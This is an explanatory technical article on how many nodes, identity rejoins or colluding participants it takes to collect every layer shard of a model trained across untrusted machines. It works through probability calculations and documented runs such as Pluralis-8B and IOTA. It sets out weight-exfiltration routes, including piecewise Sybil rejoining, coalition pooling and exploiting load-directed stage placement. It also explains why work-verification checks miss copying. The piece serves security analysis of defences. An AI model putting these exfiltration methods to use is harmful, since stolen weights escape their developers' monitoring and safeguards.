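# How many participants or rejoins it takes to collect every layer of a model trained across untrusted nodes

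## What is a layer shard, and why would someone want all of them?

Decentralised training means training one AI model on many computers that belong to different people and exchange data over the ordinary internet. If the model is too large for any one of those computers, the organisers can cut it into consecutive blocks of layers and give each machine one block. A layer shard is a copy of the numbers that make up one block. A single shard is of little use, but someone who collects a shard of every block can put them in order to get the whole model. Public runs of this kind are recent. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, which documents a system built for such runs, lists three, the first from September 2025 and the latest from September 2026.

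### Weights and stages

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer's weights are numbers that set how strongly each input counts towards each output. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The weights account for nearly all the difference between a good language model and a useless one of the same design. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe them as the crucial information behind a model's useful responses. The code that runs a model is often public, so copying the weights amounts to copying the model.

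There are two common ways to spread training over many machines. In data parallelism, at least in its plain form, every machine holds all the weights and works on its own share of the examples. That requires machines big enough for the whole model, and it leaves nothing to collect, since each participant has a full copy from the first day. Pipeline parallelism splits the model itself. Each machine holds one stage, a consecutive block of layers, and S is the number of stages. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, write the network as

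F = f_S ∘ … ∘ f_1

where ∘ means "applied after". Stage i computes X_i = f_i(X_{i−1}; θ_i): it takes the output of the previous stage, X_{i−1}, applies its own weights θ_i, and produces X_i. These intermediate outputs are the activations. With four stages, an input X_0 becomes f_4(f_3(f_2(f_1(X_0)))).

A training step goes through the stages twice, and no stage ever needs another's weights. On the forward pass, activations travel from the first stage to the last, which compares the result with the right answer and computes the error. On the backward pass, the last stage calculates how the error would change if its input changed slightly, and sends this gradient of the activations to the stage before it. That stage uses the gradient to correct its weights and to compute the gradient it sends back.

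In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a public run that trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters (roughly, weights) split this way into seven stages. Machines passed activations and their gradients between stages but kept the weights of their own stage. An average stage has about 1.2 billion parameters, which take up some 2.5 gigabytes at two bytes each. Any home computer can store that, and all seven shards would fit on a cheap memory stick.

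### Why each stage has several replicas

A pipeline with one machine per stage would run at the speed of its slowest machine, and one lost connection would stop it. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) therefore lets several machines serve the same stage. Each machine can send its output to any machine in the next stage, so faster machines take more of the work, and if one disconnects, the others in its stage take over its share. Training continues as long as every stage has at least one active machine.

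A node is one machine or GPU, a participant is the person or group behind it, and an identity is the account or key under which it registers. The R nodes that hold the same stage at the same time are its replicas. A slot is one node's place in the run, so there are R × S slots. Replicas work on different examples but average their weights from time to time. This keeps them nearly identical, so one replica's shard of a stage is about as good to a collector as another's.

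Nodes constantly leave and join during a run, which is called churn. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 joins and 607 departures in 40 days, or about 17 joins a day. Before a new node can do any work, it must download the current weights of its stage, either from other nodes in that stage or from a stored checkpoint. A system that can survive churn must therefore keep supplying shards to new nodes throughout the run.

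### Why the organisers might withhold the full set

The economic reason is that people pay for access to a model only if they can't get it for free elsewhere. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and contributors who supply the hardware will want a return. Long and colleagues argue that contributors can get one only if the model is excludable, meaning available only through the training network. A participant with a full copy could use it privately or, as *A Third Path* (Long, 2025) points out, serve it more cheaply than the people who paid for the training. Pluralis Research's *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* proposes giving contributors part-ownership of the model in proportion to their work, and that ownership would be worth little after a leak. An incomplete leak also does damage to the extent that it saves a copier compute, which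 the excludability ratio measures. All of these arguments come from one company, Pluralis, which Long founded to build such networks. They don't apply to volunteers who plan to publish the weights after training.

Collecting every shard matters for security because nobody can recall a copied model. A developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, limit or revoke access, update its safeguards and switch it off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it to stop refusing requests and pass it on without the developer knowing. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to carry similar risks to openly released ones, possibly with none of the mitigations, since a thief has no reputation or legal standing to protect. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed,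 publicly documented theft of model weights. However, collecting shards from an open run doesn't require the break-in that stealing weights from a company does.

Withholding the full set of layers from participants protects against misuse mainly where a responsible host still controls the model. A true peer-to-peer network may have no such host, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that such a network could train or run a model with no obvious point of intervention. Long and colleagues concede a related drawback of their own design, which is that making the weights impossible to extract also makes them impossible to inspect or disable.

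Someone may also want every shard to escape shared control of a model, a motive that has little to do with money or misuse. Several parties may want a model that none of them can run without the others' consent. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses "model splitting" for this purpose, with each party holding a separate subset of the parameters. If one party quietly acquires the rest, the arrangement has failed, whatever that party does with the model.

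### Three routes to a full set

Coverage means having obtained at least one shard of every stage. A draw is one assignment of a stage to a node the attacker controls. For example, a toy run with four stages and three replicas of each has twelve slots. If twenty nodes are available, the run fills its slots at random and the remaining eight nodes wait.

An attacker can hold many nodes at once. If she runs five in a four-stage model and they land on stages 2, 4, 2, 1 and 3, she has coverage once the last one joins. She needed one more than the minimum of four because two nodes landed on stage 2. The advantage of this approach is that all the shards come from the same moment, so they fit together as they are. The drawback is that she has to pay for five machines, and for many more in a real run with dozens of stages.

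A run could respond by restricting each participant to a single stage, as Long and colleagues suggest. The attacker then has to pass for several people by using Sybil identities, which look independent but belong to one participant. The name goes back to Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which showed how hard these identities are to rule out when no trusted authority vouches for who is who. Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer systems in general, but he mentions systems that divide a task among several sites so that no site learns too much, and notes that this protection fails if the sites secretly belong to one participant.

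An attacker with only one machine can collect every layer by rejoining repeatedly. Suppose he joins and receives stage 3. He copies the shard, leaves, and comes back under a new identity. This time he gets stage 1, and on later visits he gets stage 3 again, then 4, then 2. After joining five times, he has all four stages without ever having more than one machine in the run. Long and colleagues call this a piecewise Sybil attack, and it is the threat that most concerns them, because a training run lasts long enough for a great many attempts. Testing whether each newcomer has real hardware does not stop it. Douceur proved that if a system tests identities one after another instead of all together, a single machine can present as many as it likes, because it can reuse the same resources for each test. However, the attacker's shards come from different points in training, because training continued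 between his visits, so his copy of stage 3 is older than his copy of stage 2.

Participants can also pool their shards. Suppose six contributors, each with one gaming PC and one genuine identity, meet in a chat group for the run. Between them they hold stages 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, so if they share their shards, all six have the whole model. They would pass a check for Sybil identities, because nobody ran a second machine, rejoined or lied about who they were. They also hold their stages simultaneously, so they can copy them all at the same time. Cryptographers have long treated this as a standard case. *Information-theoretic security without an honest majority* (2007) defines colluding participants as ones who follow the protocol but pool their information. In their calculations, Long and colleagues count a coalition as one attacker with the combined number of nodes. The difficulty for the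 members is finding each other and trusting each other not to report the plan.

The routes combine freely. Three friends with two machines apiece who each rejoin once have up to twelve draws between them.

### Copying does not show up in the work

A node needs its stage's weights to compute that stage, so the run sends them to it. An attacker can therefore get the weights without breaking into anything, simply by keeping a copy. His node can otherwise do all its assigned work correctly and on time.

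Cryptographers call such a participant honest-but-curious. *Cryptography in a Quantum World* (2008) defines this player as one who follows the protocol exactly but may read and copy whatever it delivers to him, without affecting its execution. Checking his work therefore doesn't reveal the copying. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes a check designed to catch sabotage in pipeline training. Trusted verifier nodes between the stages keep a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through, and flag any node whose output strays too far from it. In experiments with up to 176 workers, the check caught most of the sabotage that would have seriously harmed training. But a node that computes its stage correctly sends the same numbers whether or not it has also saved the weights to disk. Repeating every computation on a second machine would not expose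 the copy either, because the two results would agree.

Checks on participants' work mean that an attacker must spend computing power on each draw. Long and colleagues assume that every participant must prove it has at least one working node and must contribute valid activations, so an attacker cannot fill slots with nonexistent machines. If the run rewards contributors, the attacker also earns the normal reward for honest work while collecting shards, which may offset some of the expense.

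Encrypted computation and tamper-resistant hardware both aim to hide the weights from the node that computes with them, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists both as alternatives to splitting the model. Long and colleagues judge that the cryptographic versions require too much computation and communication at the scale of a large model. Without such protection, the organisers can observe which identities join, how often, and with how many nodes, and can decide where to place each node.

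### Notation

Five symbols are enough for the calculations. The right-hand column gives their values in the toy run.

| Symbol | Meaning | Toy run |
|---|---|---|
| S | number of stages | 4 |
| R | replicas of each stage | 3 |
| C | nodes available to the run, working or waiting | 20 |
| a | nodes the attacker or coalition controls | 5 (many at once), 1 (rejoining), 6 (pooling) |
| p = a/C | attacker share | 0.25, 0.05, 0.3 |

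Long and colleagues write A where the table has a. If the run fills slots at random from a large pool, p is approximately the chance that any given slot goes to the attacker, who would hold about p × R × S slots at a time on average. The rejoining attacker in the toy run holds an average of 0.6 of a slot, so his one node spends 40% of its time waiting.

The attacker share p is a share of nodes, not of people or accounts, so opening a hundred accounts for one GPU does not change p, though it may change how many draws that GPU gets over the run. The toy values of p are also far larger than is likely in practice. Long and colleagues consider p between 0.00001 and 0.01, with roughly 3 to 100 replicas and 10 to 100 stages. The run that Avraham and colleagues describe has seven stages, which is below that range. Using the same number of replicas, R, for every stage is also a simplification. Dolatabadi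 and colleagues let the number vary by stage, and under purely random placement a collector would usually obtain the stage with the fewest replicas last.

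## How do real open training runs decide who holds which stage?

Assigning machines to stages at random keeps the arithmetic simple but would slow training, because the stage with the least computing power limits the speed of all the others. Organisers prefer to send new machines to the stages that are short of capacity. This design goes back to SWARM parallelism, which also moves machines between stages from time to time to even out the load. Petals, by some of the same researchers, splits trained models in a similar way so that volunteers can run them together.

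### Joining a run on Agora

Of the systems that strangers can join, Pluralis's Agora has the most detailed public documentation. A single service, the authorizer, controls admission. According to Avraham and colleagues, it can check that a machine is fast enough, runs an unmodified copy of the client software, accepts connections from other nodes, and belongs to an account the operator could bar. For Pluralis-8B, the public run of May and June 2026, a contributor needed a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of RAM, a 200 Mbit/s connection and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Because of the delay limit, Pluralis Research's *Agora Client* tells people who rent a machine to pick one in North America.

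The authorizer also picks each contributor's stage. If contributors chose for themselves, popular stages would have spare replicas while others had too few machines and slowed the whole pipeline. The authorizer therefore sends each newcomer to a stage that is short of machines (load-directed placement), and it can assign heavier stages to stronger machines. This is meant to speed up training, but it also makes several nodes that join together less likely to land on the same stage than if they were placed at random.

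According to Pluralis Research's *Contributor Join Flow*, the contributor's client then presents a token from an account with Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. If the run is full, the authorizer rejects the request. Otherwise it assigns a stage and supplies a link to a recent checkpoint of that stage in cloud storage. The client downloads the weights and the optimizer state (running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of its corrections). The download takes between tens of seconds and a few minutes on a stable connection at the minimum speed.

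The client may then have to wait in a join queue, with the shard already on its disk. Each arrival forces the nodes to reorganise the shared directory they use to find each other, and too many arrivals at once could destabilise the run. The queue only staggers the entry of nodes for which there is room.

When its turn comes, the node still can't do useful work, because its weights are out of date. Pluralis-8B saved checkpoints every 500 training steps, or about every seven hours at roughly 50 seconds a step. A stale replica would drag its stage backwards, so the node goes through two catch-up phases:

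- For 400 steps, or about five and a half hours, it processes no examples and only receives averaged weights from the other nodes in its stage. Each averaging round covers 5% of the weights and there is one round every 20 steps, so 400 steps is just long enough to refresh all of them.
- For another 100 steps, or nearly an hour and a half, it processes real examples to bring its optimizer state up to date, but the stage still leaves its weights out of the average.

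So a contributor has a complete shard within minutes of authorization and, if all the averaging rounds succeed, a fully refreshed one by the end of the first phase, before its machine has computed anything for the run. The defender is therefore in a weaker position than Long and colleagues assume, since in their setting every participant must contribute valid activations. In Agora, a draw mainly requires a machine that meets the requirements and a wait for a free place.

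### Accounts, keys and returning nodes

Each node has its own cryptographic key, which the client creates on first use. The authorizer ties that key to the contributor's account and rejects it if it already belongs to someone else. Pluralis Research's *Advanced*, a page for people with several graphics cards, sets a maximum of five active nodes per account, which Pluralis may relax during a run. This limit happens to equal the number of stages that contributors could join in Pluralis-8B. How well any such limit works depends on how hard it is to get another account.

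After admitting a node, the authorizer signs a credential containing the node's identity, its public key and an expiry date. Other nodes check the signature themselves and reject any node without a valid credential, so an uninvited machine can't connect to a stage and request data. Credentials are short-lived, so the operator can expel a node by not renewing its credential. The expelled node stops receiving updates but can keep the shard it already has.

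A node that restarts with the same key keeps its identity and its record of contributions. Pluralis Research's *Fault Tolerance* adds that a node that falls too many steps behind must repeat both catch-up phases. Whether a restarted node also gets its old stage back (sticky assignment) matters a great deal to an attacker who plans to leave and rejoin, but Pluralis's restart instructions don't cover it.

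Pluralis has the data to enforce sticky assignment. The authorizer's database records each node's account and assigned stage, and a separate monitoring service records when each node was present. The monitor checks that each node is authorized and serves its assigned stage, and that every stage has enough replicas. Pluralis could also use these records to count how many different stages each account has received over a run, but Avraham and colleagues don't list that among the monitor's checks.

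### Pluralis-8B in numbers

Pluralis-8B ran from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Its 32 layers were split into seven stages: a head with six layers, five body stages with four each, and a tail with six. It trained on 500 billion tokens (word fragments) by the paper's count, or 531.8 billion according to Pluralis Research's list of past runs. Only Pluralis's own machines took part in the first 5,000 steps. Outside contributors could join after that, but only in the body stages.

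The number of replicas varied by stage. Pluralis ran all 8 nodes of the head and all 16 of the tail. Each body stage had 4 Pluralis nodes and about 12 contributor nodes. Pluralis capped contributor nodes at 60 across the run, which makes roughly 104 nodes in total. One contributor node was therefore about 1% of the working nodes, which is at the top of the range of attacker shares that Long and colleagues consider. Their range suits networks of thousands of machines, and no run of this kind has come close to that size yet.

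The 669 joins came from 330 contributor nodes, which belonged to 176 operators. On average, a node joined twice and an operator almost four times. The busiest day was 20 May, with 107 joins. Load-directed placement balanced the five body stages as intended, with each holding between 19.5% and 20.4% of the contributor nodes over the run. If turnover was similar in all five, the system gave outsiders about 130 copies of each body stage in five weeks.

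Avraham and colleagues don't report how long nodes stayed, but we can estimate the average from their figures. Sixty places over roughly 34 days come to about 2,040 node-days, or about three days for each of the 669 visits. The typical stay could be much shorter, since a few machines that never left would pull the average up.

The authorizer received 3.3 million join requests from 612 clients, counted by IP address, and turned down 99.98% of them, nearly always because the run was full. Clients retry automatically, often thousands of times. Only 208 clients got in, 106 of them more than once. Those that got in waited a median of 5.8 hours, and the slowest tenth waited two days or longer. Someone trying to collect shards by rejoining would have had to compete for a place on every visit, so in this run the cap on contributors probably slowed collection more than any security check did. The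 cap would slow collection much less in a run with empty places.

### What sets the number of stages and replicas

A stage has to fit on the smallest machine allowed in the run. With 24 GB graphics cards, Pluralis put about 900 million parameters in each body stage. Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture* describes a newer layout with 13 stages (a head, eleven bodies and a tail). It doesn't name the run, but this is probably the layout of Pluralis-13B, a September 2026 test run on 62.4 billion tokens, since both use a new central store for coordination records. If so, stages stayed at around a billion parameters and their number grew with the model. If that pattern continued, a model of 100 billion parameters would need something like 100 stages on home hardware.

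Organisers have a reason to keep stages few and large, because every extra stage adds a network hop for each example. But large stages take longer to download, which leaves newcomers with staler weights. Large stages also make averaging slower and more likely to fail.

The number of replicas is also limited because they drift apart between averaging rounds, and adding more increases the risk that they drift too far. The tail was the bottleneck of Pluralis-8B, but Avraham and colleagues left it at 16 nodes because they expected more replicas to slow learning by more than they sped up processing. If that holds for larger models, R will stay closer to 10 or 20 than to 100, the top of Long and colleagues' range, and big runs will grow mainly by adding stages.

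### Who had the whole model?

According to the Agora paper's abstract, "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This is true of each machine and of the contributors, but not of Pluralis.

Pluralis had nodes in all seven stages throughout the run. These nodes periodically saved checkpoints to cloud storage, where contributors downloaded their shards. They also did all the averaging, so contributors regularly sent them updated weights. Avraham and colleagues analysed how far replicas drift apart using snapshots that Pluralis's nodes took every 500 steps. They concede in the body of the paper that the run was not decentralised and depended on Pluralis's nodes, and they present full decentralisation as a goal. It would be more accurate to say that no contributor held the full weights. The distinction matters for security because anyone who broke into Pluralis's machines or storage could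 take the model without joining the run.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. The run's dashboard, which Pluralis Research hosts, showed the company's share at 92% in May 2026, when there were only 61 nodes and contributors had apparently just begun to arrive. The share was lower once the contributor places had filled up. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, the head and tail nodes alone supplied 30% of the computing power. If Pluralis's body nodes were as powerful as its head and tail nodes, its overall share was about 56%.

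Contributors could never have collected every layer, however many nodes they ran or times they rejoined. The most they could collect was the five body stages, which contain 20 of the 32 layers and about 4.5 billion of the 8.6 billion parameters. They would have had to train a new head and tail to put text in and get predictions out.

Avraham and colleagues link to the code and the dashboard but mention no release of the finished weights, so there was at least something to keep secret. The weights probably weren't worth much, because the team wanted to show that the system trains about as well as a datacentre, not to produce a leading model. Pluralis-8B is therefore a poor test of how hard people would try to collect a valuable model.

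### IOTA, Orion-100B and Covenant-72B

IOTA is a similar system from the company Macrocosmos. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants, known as miners, for computing work. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a central orchestrator that assigns each miner a stage when the miner registers. The miner waits for the next full synchronisation and copies the weights from miners already at that stage, so, as in Agora, it receives its shard before doing any work. The paper's description of a miner's working cycle includes no step at which the miner changes stage.

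IOTA also has validators, which check miners by repeating part of their work. This gives participants a way to collect shards that they don't have in Agora. A validator needs the weights of the miner it checks, and it copies them at a full synchronisation. The system assigns validators to miners at random, so a validator that kept its copies could gradually accumulate shards from different stages through its normal work, perhaps eventually all of them. Quinque and colleagues also describe a globally accessible database for the data that miners, validators and the orchestrator produce, which helps with auditing but is hard to reconcile with keeping a model secret. They give model size, not secrecy, as their reason for splitting the model, because they want to train models that don't fit on one miner's machine.

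*Orion-100B*, by Cruz, describes the largest IOTA run. The run split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages with three replicas each, on 48 datacentre GPUs at five sites in the United States, and stopped after about two days because of cost. Each stage held about six billion parameters, which fit because the GPUs had 80 GB of memory. A cycle of training and synchronisation took about two hours, so a newcomer on the same timetable would have had its shard within roughly that time.

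Newcomers could not join the Orion-100B run. Cruz lists untrusted contributors as a future feature, so the run shows that training with 16 stages can work but is not evidence about collectors. An earlier IOTA launch, in June 2025, had five stages and did admit strangers, but it broke down almost immediately because of overload and attacks. At Cruz's price of $1.25 an hour for each GPU, one machine for every stage of Orion-100B would cost $20 an hour, so hardware costs alone would not deter a serious attacker.

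Covenant-72B, another large run over the internet, used data parallelism, so its layers weren't split among peers and didn't need to be collected. According to Cruz, whose project competes with it, every peer hosts the full model on eight high-end GPUs that cost about $50 an hour.

| Run | Stages | Replicas per stage | Who assigns the stage | When the shard arrives | Limit per account | Who else holds every stage |
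|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 7, of which 5 open to contributors | head 8, body about 16, tail 16 | authorizer, by load | after authorization, before any work | 5 active nodes | Pluralis |
| IOTA (general design) | varies; 5 at the 2025 launch | varies | orchestrator, at registration | next full synchronisation, before any work | — | possibly validators, over time |
| Orion-100B | 16 | 3 | Macrocosmos | no open joining | no open joining | Macrocosmos |
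| Covenant-72B | not split | every peer has a full copy | nobody | on joining | — | every peer |

### Which defences exist today

Agora uses admission checks, accounts, signed credentials and caps on numbers. The log of rejected requests from Pluralis-8B includes modified clients, unreachable machines and invalid tokens, but these and outdated clients together made up less than 0.5% of rejections. Agora does not yet implement defences against participants who set out to disrupt training, which Pluralis Research's *Overview* lists as future work. Avraham and colleagues mention making weights impossible to extract as an extension of the design, but the settings they publish for Pluralis-8B don't include boundary transforms, which would make shards from different times incompatible. They describe how incoming nodes are placed, but don't describe rotating nodes already in the run.

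IOTA's design included validators from the start. Its initial release did not include CLASP, a more elaborate method that estimates how much each miner improves the model and is meant to expose cheats. The validators and CLASP both check for bad work but not for copying.

Only the rule that kept contributors out of the head and tail made full coverage impossible in Pluralis-8B. Pluralis adopted it for performance, because those two stages needed stable machines with fast connections. That reason is already weakening for the head. In tests on a smaller model, Avraham and colleagues found that storing the weights more compactly roughly halved the head's size, to about that of a body stage, and they note that this could open it to contributors. The tail would then be the only stage contributors could not hold.

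## How many nodes must an attacker hold at one moment?

An attacker needs at least S nodes, where S is the number of stages, because each node holds only one stage. How many more she needs depends on how the run assigns nodes to stages. With seven stages and random assignment, she should expect to need about 18 nodes. If the run assigns each new node to the stage with the fewest nodes, seven can be enough.

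A participant can hold the minimum of S nodes and still be a tiny part of the run, because S nodes fill only 1/R of the R × S slots. In a run with seven stages and 16 replicas of each, seven nodes fill 6% of the slots. With 100 replicas, S nodes fill only 1%, which is within the range of attacker shares that Long and colleagues consider. They think an attacker would probably have fewer than S nodes, since a large run needs far more computing power than any one participant can supply. But the need for S nodes is weak protection in a heavily replicated run, and the way the run places nodes matters more.

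### Each node gets a random stage

Suppose the system assigns each node to one of S stages at random, with every stage equally likely regardless of where earlier nodes went. Collecting every stage is then the coupon collector problem, in which each packet of cereal contains one of several coupons and a customer wants the full set. *Applying coupon-collecting theory to computer-aided assessments* (Goldie, Cornish and Robinson, 2010) derives the two standard results while working out how many randomly generated tests it takes to see every question.

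The first result is the average number of draws. Suppose the attacker adds nodes one at a time and already holds i of the S stages. The next node brings a new stage with probability (S − i)/S, so she needs S/(S − i) more nodes on average to get one. Adding up these waits from the first stage to the last gives

expected draws = S/S + S/(S − 1) + … + S/1 = S × H_S, where H_S = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/S.

For seven stages, the average waits are 1, 1.17, 1.4, 1.75, 2.33, 3.5 and 7 nodes, which add up to 18.15. The last two waits make up more than half of that total. The average total is 41.3 nodes for 13 stages and 54.1 for 16. For a larger number of stages S, it is close to S × (ln S + 0.58), so doubling the number of stages somewhat more than doubles the number of nodes.

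An attacker who has to rent all her machines in advance cares more about the second result, the probability that a given number of nodes, a, covers everything. The chance that all of them miss one particular stage is (1 − 1/S)^a. Adding this up over the S stages counts the cases in which she misses two stages twice, so we have to subtract those, then correct for the cases with three missing stages, and so on. If choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n, the result is

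P(coverage) = Σ_j (−1)^j × choose(S, j) × (1 − j/S)^a, for j from 0 to S.

With seven stages and 18 nodes, the probability of holding every stage is 1 − 0.437 + 0.049 − 0.001, or about 0.61. With only seven nodes, it is 0.006, because each must land on a different stage. An attacker has an even chance with 16 nodes and a 91% chance with 28, but needs 43, more than twice the average number needed, to reach 99%.

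Stages with fewer replicas make collection slower. Suppose Pluralis had opened all seven stages of Pluralis-8B and filled their slots at random. The head had about half as many replicas as each of the other stages, so a node would have been half as likely to land there. Wild, Janson and colleagues (2011), in *Coupon Collecting and Transversals of Hypergraphs*, quote a general formula for unequal chances. By that formula, collecting all seven stages would take an average of 20.4 nodes, compared with 18.15 if the chances were equal.

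### The run has a fixed number of slots

Independent placement only approximates a real run, because each slot holds one node. Once the attacker has a node on stage 3, one of that stage's slots is taken, so her next node is slightly more likely to land on a different stage. She therefore wastes fewer nodes on duplicates than she would under independent placement.

If her nodes occupy a random set of a slots out of R × S, the chance of missing one particular stage is choose(RS − R, a)/choose(RS, a), a standard result that Wild and colleagues also use. Putting terms of this kind in place of the powers gives

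P(coverage) = Σ_j (−1)^j × choose(S, j) × choose(R(S − j), a)/choose(RS, a).

The difference is large in a small run. In the toy run, with four stages and three replicas, an attacker with five nodes has a 23% chance of covering every stage under independent placement and a 41% chance under the fixed grid. In the grid, there are 792 ways to choose five of the twelve slots, and 4 × 3 × 27 = 324 of them cover all four stages, with two slots in one stage and one in each of the others.

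With a fixed grid, holding enough nodes also guarantees that the attacker covers every stage, whereas no number of nodes guarantees this under independent placement. In the toy run, any three stages have nine slots between them, so a tenth node must be in the fourth stage. In general, R(S − 1) + 1 nodes guarantee coverage.

The average number of nodes has a compact formula as well. If she fills a grid of N slots in random order, the first node to land in a given group of m slots is number (N + 1)/(m + 1) on average. Applying this to single stages, pairs of stages and so on, with the same alternating signs, gives

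expected nodes = (RS + 1) × [1 − R/(R + 1) × 2R/(2R + 1) × … × SR/(SR + 1)].

This formula and the counts below for load-directed placement are derived here from the standard results and the placement rules, not taken from a published analysis of a training run. The table compares the formula with independent placement.

| Stages | Minimum | Average, 3 replicas | Average, 16 replicas | Average, independent placement |
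|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 11.4 |
| 7 | 7 | 12.0 | 16.6 | 18.2 |
| 13 | 13 | 25.1 | 37.2 | 41.3 |
| 16 | 16 | 31.9 | 48.3 | 54.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 243 | 440 | 519 |

With 16 replicas, the coupon collector formula is only about 10 to 20% too high except in the smallest runs, but with three replicas it is much too high. For a run the size of Orion-100B, with 16 stages and three replicas of each, the formula assumes independent placement and gives an average of 54.1 nodes, more than the run's 48 slots. The correct average is about 32, or two thirds of the slots, so random placement would protect an open run of that shape well.

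The fixed grid is also the best model for a coalition that forms among people already in the run, since its members did not choose when to join or which stage to hold. Pluralis-8B had about 12 contributor nodes per open stage. Nine contributors with one node each would have had about a 50% chance of together holding all five open stages, and ten would have had a 60% chance.

### Newcomers go where they are needed

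SWARM and Agora both place newcomers by load instead of at random. SWARM (Ryabinin et al.) measures load by the queue of work waiting at each stage and sends each newcomer to the stage with the longest queue.

If every stage starts with the same number of equally powerful nodes and nobody else joins or leaves, an attacker who adds S nodes one after another is certain to cover all S stages. Her first node gives one stage an extra machine, so the rule that keeps the pipeline balanced sends her second to a different stage. No stage gets a second new node until all the others have had one. For seven stages, the number of nodes she needs falls from about 18 to seven, and the chance of success with seven nodes rises from 0.6% to 100%. For 100 stages, she needs 100 nodes instead of about 500.

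IOTA (Quinque et al.) could have the same weakness, because it lets miners register at any time. If its orchestrator tends to assign new miners to stages that are short of them, a group registering together would spread across the stages in the same way.

In practice the attacker will usually need more than S nodes, for several reasons.

**If the stages are uneven when she arrives, her first nodes fill the gaps.** Avraham and colleagues report that in Pluralis-8B, the largest gap on any day between the fullest and emptiest body stages was about three contributors. If four stages have 12 contributors and the fifth has nine, her first three nodes all go to the fifth. She then needs 4.8 more on average to reach the other four. Her total is 7.8, still well below the 11.4 she would need under independent placement.

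**Other people join at the same time.** Each of their nodes takes a place on a stage she may have wanted. Suppose that in the toy run every second newcomer belongs to someone else, and the system chooses at random between equally short stages. She gets two different stages in each round of four arrivals, but the next round may repeat them. The average number of nodes she needs rises from four to 7.2, compared with 8.3 under independent placement. If her nodes are a small part of a steady stream of arrivals, load-directed placement hardly helps her.

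**The system may choose at random among all stages that need machines, rather than always choosing the one that needs them most.** Suppose seven stages each have room for ten more nodes and the authorizer picks among them at random. The attacker's first seven nodes would land on seven different stages only 0.6% of the time, the same as if the authorizer ignored load. Avraham and colleagues say that the authorizer picks a stage that requires additional capacity, which could mean either method. The small gaps between stages suggest that it stays close to choosing the stage with the greatest need.

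**Load measurements may be out of date.** In the large SWARM experiments, nodes rebalanced every 300 seconds. Several newcomers that choose a stage from the same reading could all join the same stage. The attacker would then need more nodes, but this would also defeat the purpose of the rule, so organisers have a reason to fix it.

If the run is full, a place opens only when somebody leaves, and the newcomer joins the stage that lost a node. Her stage therefore depends on who left. If all the other contributors are equally likely to leave, and the attacker keeps her own nodes running, the places she wins are a random set of slots, as in the fixed grid. With five open stages and 12 contributor places in each, she would need 10.3 nodes on average to cover every stage. Five nodes, the most that one Agora account may run, would cover all five stages only 4.6% of the time, whereas they would always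 do so in a balanced run with room for everyone.

Pluralis-8B filled its contributor places within two days of admitting the first contributor and then stayed full, so load-directed placement would have helped a collector mainly in those two days. It could have helped again around step 40,000, when many contributor nodes left at once, although other people were also waiting for those places. A run that has trouble attracting contributors would be exposed for much longer.

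Organisers can place nodes at random and still keep the stages balanced. Suppose seven stages each need four nodes and 28 nodes are waiting, seven of which are the attacker's. If the system admits all 28 together and assigns them at random, with four to each stage, her nodes cover all seven stages only 1.4% of the time. If it admits her seven first, one at a time, balancing puts one in each stage. Assigning nodes in shuffled batches would therefore keep most of the protection of random placement, provided enough honest nodes are waiting. It would do little in a quiet period when most of the newcomers are hers.

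### What stages, replicas and waiting nodes do to the cost

Splitting the model into more stages means an attacker must hold more nodes under every placement rule. The minimum grows in proportion to the number of stages, and the average under random placement grows somewhat faster. If large models end up with around 100 stages and 16 replicas of each, an attacker would need about 440 of the 1,600 slots on average under random placement, but only 100 under ideal load-directed placement.

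Adding replicas can raise or lower the number of nodes an attacker needs. If all of her nodes get into the run, extra replicas raise that number slightly, because each stage has more room for duplicates. With seven stages, going from 3 to 16 replicas raises the average from 12.0 nodes to 16.6, and no number of replicas can raise it above 18.15. But if more nodes want to join than there are slots, extra replicas lower the number sharply, because they let more of her nodes in. Suppose 1,000 nodes compete for a run with seven stages and the system fills the slots at random. For an even chance of covering every stage, she needs about 545 of the 1,000 nodes with three replicas per stage, about 137 with 16, and only 23 with 100.

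Extra stages also add slots when there is a queue, so they help the defender less than the simple coupon calculation implies. In the pool of 1,000 with 16 replicas, going from 7 to 13 stages raises the number of nodes an attacker must hold from 137 to about 169, an increase of less than a quarter.

A larger pool of nodes raises the cost because more of the attacker's nodes have to wait. If C nodes compete for the slots, the chance of coverage becomes

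P(coverage) = Σ_j (−1)^j × choose(S, j) × choose(C − Rj, a)/choose(C, a).

In the toy run, the attacker's five nodes had a 41% chance of coverage when all of them got in. When 20 nodes compete for the 12 slots, that chance falls to 6%. With seven stages and 16 replicas, there are 112 slots, and she needs 15 nodes for an even chance if the pool has 112 nodes, or 137 if it has 1,000. Both are about 14% of the pool, so her cost grows roughly in proportion to the pool's size. This protection depends on each waiting node needing real hardware. If one machine can hold several places in the queue, the attacker can increase her share of the pool without paying for more GPUs.

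Long and colleagues use a simpler approximation, which they note requires the pool to be much larger than the run. They assume that each slot goes to the attacker independently with probability p. At a given moment, her chance of holding a given stage is then 1 − (1 − p)^R, and her chance of holding every stage is (1 − (1 − p)^R)^S. For the toy run, this gives 11% instead of 6%. It also gives a small positive chance to an attacker with fewer than S nodes, who can't succeed at all.

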